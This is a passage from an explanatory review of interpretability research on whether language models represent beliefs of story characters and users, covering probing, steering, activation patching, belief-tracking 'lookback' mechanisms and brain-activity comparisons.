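To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to intervene by changing the model's activity and checking whether its answers change accordingly. They can steer the model by adding numbers that push its activity in a chosen direction, or copy part of its activity from one story into another. They also try random changes of a similar size, because a large enough disturbance will alter any network's answers.

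*Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a probe could detect how expert the model's audience was, but steering along the probe's direction had no effect on what the model wrote. The study concludes that the model encodes the audience's expertise without acting on it. The model may instead use this information in a form that the probe didn't detect.

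Probe scores, like prediction scores, need a baseline. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes a version of the gap-closed formula in which the baseline is the score achievable from simple features of the input, and the upper limit is the best score achievable from the full input. In one test, a probe closed about the same share of the gap on a new kind of data (82%) as it had before (78%), although its R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The upper limit had also fallen, from 0.82 to 0.47. Judged by R² alone, the network would have seemed to have stopped tracking the fact in question.

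### Whether a statement is true for Noor

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used both methods on stories like this one. Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. The researchers added a statement about the pitcher to each story, which produced four cases:

| | "The pitcher contains almond milk" | "The pitcher contains oat milk" |
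|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | True, and Noor believes it | False, and Noor doesn't believe it |
| Noor doesn't see the swap | True, but Noor doesn't believe it | False, but Noor believes it |

Researchers trained probes on each attention head of Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Attention heads are the parts of a network that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Probes on many heads could detect whether the statement was true. Probes on most heads could not detect whether the character Noor believed it, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers did so with over 80% accuracy.

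Whether Noor believes the statement depends on both what she saw and what the statement says, so a single cue like "asleep" can't explain this result. A probe that just adds up separate evidence about these two facts can get at most three of the four cases right, or 75% if they are equally common. The network had therefore probably already combined the two facts, although choosing the best of many heads makes the result look a little stronger than it is.

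Zhu and colleagues then steered the model and asked it what characters believed:

| Change to the activity | Correct when the character saw the change | Correct when the character didn't | Both versions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Random direction | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Towards "the character believes it" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Towards "the character believes it, but it is false" | 85% | 66% | 58% |

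Pushing any model away from the facts would make it more accurate about mistaken characters and less accurate about informed ones. This may be all that happened in a second model, DeepSeek-7B, where accuracy on mistaken characters rose from 47% to 74% but the share of stories with both versions correct hardly changed (37% to 38%). In Mistral that share nearly doubled, so Mistral seems to have had information about the characters' beliefs that it usually didn't use because it was biased towards the facts.

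Steering the models along the direction found with belief questions also affected their predictions of what characters would do. For characters who hadn't seen the change, it raised Mistral's accuracy from 30% to 40% and DeepSeek's from 48% to 57%, while random changes to the models didn't help. The gains are modest and accuracy is still poor, but they are direct evidence that a model's predictions of actions can depend on something like a record of beliefs.

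*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a follow-up with more models, in which larger and instruction-tuned models represented beliefs more reliably. But irrelevant changes to the prompt disturbed the representations of other people's beliefs, while representations of the facts stayed fairly stable. The failures on altered stories may therefore begin inside the network, before the model writes its answer.

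### How a model looks up a belief

Probes can locate information about a belief without showing how the model produced it. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, propose a full mechanism, based mainly on Llama-3-70B. In a typical story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to say what Carla believes the cup contains. According to Prakash and colleagues, it does so in four steps:

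1. The model labels each person, object and drink by order of appearance. Bob, the bottle and the beer are first of their kind, and Carla, the cup and the coffee are second.
2. It attaches the labels of the person and the object to the drink, so the activity at "coffee" includes "second person, second object, second drink".
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, their labels pass to the last word of the prompt. The model finds the drink with matching labels and retrieves "second drink".
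4. It uses "second drink" to find the word itself and retrieves "coffee".

Each retrieval is called a "lookback" and works like a cloakroom. The attendant attaches a number to your coat, gives you a copy, and later uses your copy to find the coat.

To test this, Prakash and colleagues copied activity from a second story in which Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. When they copied the activity at the last word from a late layer, the model answered "tea", but when they copied it from an earlier layer, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. This makes sense if the copied activity meant "first drink", because beer was the first drink in the original story. It would be hard to explain if the model were just matching Carla's name to a nearby drink.

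They made similar swaps at each step:

| Activity swapped | Change in the answer | Layers where it worked |
|---|---|---|
| People and objects, with the drinks' activity held fixed | Coffee to beer | 20–34 |
| The drinks, with their attached labels | Coffee to beer | 33–38 |
| Last word, before the final lookback | Coffee to beer | 34–52 |
| Last word, after the final lookback | Coffee to tea | After 56 |

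The last swap worked in all 80 cases. Prakash and colleagues plot the success rates of the others layer by layer, and describe the third as consistent. All 80 were stories that the model had answered correctly, so the experiments show how it reaches right answers rather than how often. (It answered about 95% of such stories correctly.)

So far, this is mostly keeping track of details in the story. A character in these stories may not know something but never believes something false, and the same four steps would answer a factual question such as "What did Carla put in the cup?" The prompt also stated that people form beliefs only about what they do themselves or can observe, so the model didn't have to infer how beliefs depend on seeing.

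Another experiment comes closer to theory of mind. If the story says that Bob can't observe Carla, the model should answer "unknown" when asked what he believes the cup contains. When the researchers copied in activity from a story where he could observe her, the answer changed to the drink. In a middle range of layers, this worked only if they changed the activity at both the sentence about observing and the question. This fits the cloakroom picture, because changing only one copy of a number would leave the two copies mismatched. But the researchers aren't sure what this lookback retrieves. When stories had three characters, none of the three models they studied could consistently answer questions about who had seen what.

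Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied how several open models handle characters who are mistaken, such as Anna, who believes that a red cup is blue. In the models' activity, they found a "slot" that holds a colour and a "router" that selects whether the model reports the colour Anna believes the cup to be or its real colour.

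Replacing the slot's contents with those from another story changed the model's answer about Anna's belief from blue to red. The same kind of replacement changed answers about the real colour almost as strongly, so the slot doesn't record beliefs specifically. Changing the switch had a more specific effect, making the model report the real colour instead of the believed one, or the reverse, without introducing a colour from the other story. Only the switch comes close to meeting the umbrella test's requirement of changing the belief without changing the facts.

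In a companion paper, Steele and colleagues report that the same arrangement handles fiction, hypothetical situations and other times. A model may therefore process "Anna thinks the cup is blue" much as it processes "in the film, the cup is blue". A general system for keeping situations apart could still be a large part of tracking beliefs. But it doesn't cover how beliefs lead to action, and Steele and colleagues note that their materials don't test whether a model can predict action from belief.

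It is also unclear how large a model has to be to infer beliefs. Among the models that Steele and colleagues tested, those with fewer than about 3 to 7 billion parameters could not reliably work out a character's beliefs from what the character had seen. However, *Mechanist* (2026) identifies "belief heads" in Pythia-1B, which has about a billion parameters. During training, that model's performance on questions about beliefs changed in step with the effect of masking those heads. The two studies used different tasks, so the apparent threshold may depend on the task.

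### Sparse parameters and what else they disturb

If theory of mind depended on a small, separate part of a network, damaging that part should harm little else. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, searched for parameters to which scores on theory-of-mind tasks were unusually sensitive. They excluded those that mattered most for ordinary text and replaced the rest with an average value. Changing as few as 0.001% of a model's parameters (80,000 in a model with 8 billion) was enough to lower its scores, while random changes had no such effect. These are the average scores of four models on false-belief stories and their true-belief controls:

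| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 61.7% | 49.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.9% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 38.3% | 38.1% |
| Jamba-1.5-Mini | 61.8% | 63.4% |

Besides doing worse on theory-of-mind tests, the altered models were worse at copying text, especially long passages, and most did worse on a general exam covering 57 subjects. Wu and colleagues trace this to the way most of the models keep track of word order. Jamba, which handles word order differently, wasn't harmed. A model that loses track of word order will struggle to work out whether Sally left before or after Anne moved the marble, whatever it has learned about beliefs. The parameters are therefore more important for following the story, which the test requires, than for social understanding itself.

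The size of the drop should also be treated with caution, because Wu and colleagues tried many settings for each model and reported the one that lowered its theory-of-mind score most. Some scores also rose. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 18.5% to 54.5% on one kind of false-belief story but fell from 77% to 40% on stories where the character knew the truth. Its average barely changed, which looks more like a shift towards different answers than the loss of an ability.

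### What a model records about its user

Some researchers have looked for representations of the person using the model rather than of characters in a story. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Chen and colleagues built a display that shows a chatbot's estimates of its user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and its percentage confidence in each. The estimates come from probes and change as the conversation goes on. The user can also set an estimate, for example by changing gender to "male", and the chatbot then rewrites its reply.

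This lets an ordinary user see the difference between a probe and an intervention. Suppose Maria asks for holiday ideas, the display shows a high socioeconomic status, and the chatbot suggests an expensive hotel. The display alone doesn't show that the status affected the suggestion. If she sets the status to "low" and the hotel becomes a campsite, the change to the model's internal activity must have affected the suggestion. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), the display helped people notice biased behaviour and gave them a greater sense of control.

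A probe for age may only be detecting obvious clues in the text, such as a mention of grandchildren. Garg compared the results of four well-known probing studies, including one on users' demographics, with what could be predicted from the text alone. Some of the studies' claims held up, while the text largely explained others. If a probe predicts age no better than the text alone, its score can't show that the model uses an estimate of the user's age. The model may still use one, since any such estimate has to come from the text.

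*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) extends this work to 13 attributes in three newer models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It compresses the information about the user in a model's activity into a short list of numbers, called a user vector. Probes could read the attributes from this vector almost as well as from the full activity. The study also uses the vector to steer the models, with random changes for comparison. A compact description of a user that affects a model's replies would be a form of social modelling. But facts like age and education only weakly predicted individuals' survey answers, so a model could record them accurately and still predict its user poorly.

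### Centaur's match with the brain

In the preprint *Centaur*, Binz and colleagues also tested how well the numbers inside the model predict people's brain activity. They used brain scans of people playing the two-step game with the spaceships, and fitted weights to predict the activity of each brain region from those numbers. Centaur's numbers predicted brain activity better than Llama's did, although Centaur had learned only from people's choices. In a second comparison, with material far from its training data, Centaur's advantage was marginal.

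This method is a probe with a brain scan as its target, so it has the same weakness. Suppose a brain region becomes more active whenever the player finds treasure. Any record of whether the player found treasure will help to predict that region's activity, even a column of ones and zeros in a spreadsheet, which does not learn about planets as a person does. Fine-tuning on millions of choices may have made Centaur record rewards and earlier choices more clearly than Llama does. That would improve the match even if Centaur and the brain use this information in completely different ways.

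*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* reports that general-purpose models can also produce patterns that closely resemble human brain activity, with correlations of about 0.93 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.92 for Llama Maverick. Its test differed from the original, so these figures don't overturn Centaur's advantage over plain Llama, but they do suggest that a high correlation is easy to get. The paper also warns against reverse inference, concluding from a pattern of brain activity that a particular mental process is occurring. This is risky even when comparing two people, because the same brain region can take part in many processes.

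Intervening on the model would provide better evidence here too. Researchers could disrupt the part of Centaur's internal activity that predicts activity in a particular brain region, then check whether Centaur's choices change as people's do when that region is disrupted.

### From characters in stories to real people

The evidence that some models track characters' beliefs internally extends beyond very small models. Prakash and colleagues found the same mechanism in models with 14, 70 and 405 billion parameters. But outsiders can't run these experiments on the leading commercial models, because the companies don't release the parameters. Steele and colleagues could test GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 only by asking them questions, which both models answered without error.

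The simplicity of the stories is a bigger limitation. Most follow a few templates, state plainly who saw what, and need only a word or two as an answer. Prakash and colleagues found early signs of the same kind of lookback in more varied stories, including ones about characters with false beliefs, but the model held the information in different parts of its activity. A probe or intervention built for one set of stories may therefore fail on another, even if the model solves both in a similar way.

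None of these belief studies tested predictions about real people. Zhu and colleagues came closest by linking a model's record of what someone believes to its prediction of what that person will do, but only for characters in stories. The descriptions that models get in survey research seldom say what somebody has or hasn't seen, so a model that predicts Maria's answers from her job and her other opinions might never use the mechanism that tracks beliefs in the story about Carla's coffee.

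*Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) trains probes to find directions in the activity of Llama-3.3-70B that correspond to traits, such as willingness to take risks, and steers simulated people along them. Making a simulated person more cautious doesn't by itself show that it behaves as a cautious person would, and the effect may not carry over to other settings. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (Frising, 2025) found that steering a model's own personality worked reliably when the model had to choose between fixed answers, but had little effect on longer, open-ended replies.

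An experiment could connect the two kinds of research by simulating real people whose answers are already known. Suppose Maria and Dan have each given a long interview, and Dan trusts the police much less than Maria does. Researchers would look for the part of the model's activity that represents this trust and copy it from Dan's simulation into Maria's. The model's predictions for Maria should then move towards Dan's real answers on questions where trust in the police matters, such as whether she would report a theft, and stay the same on questions about her job.
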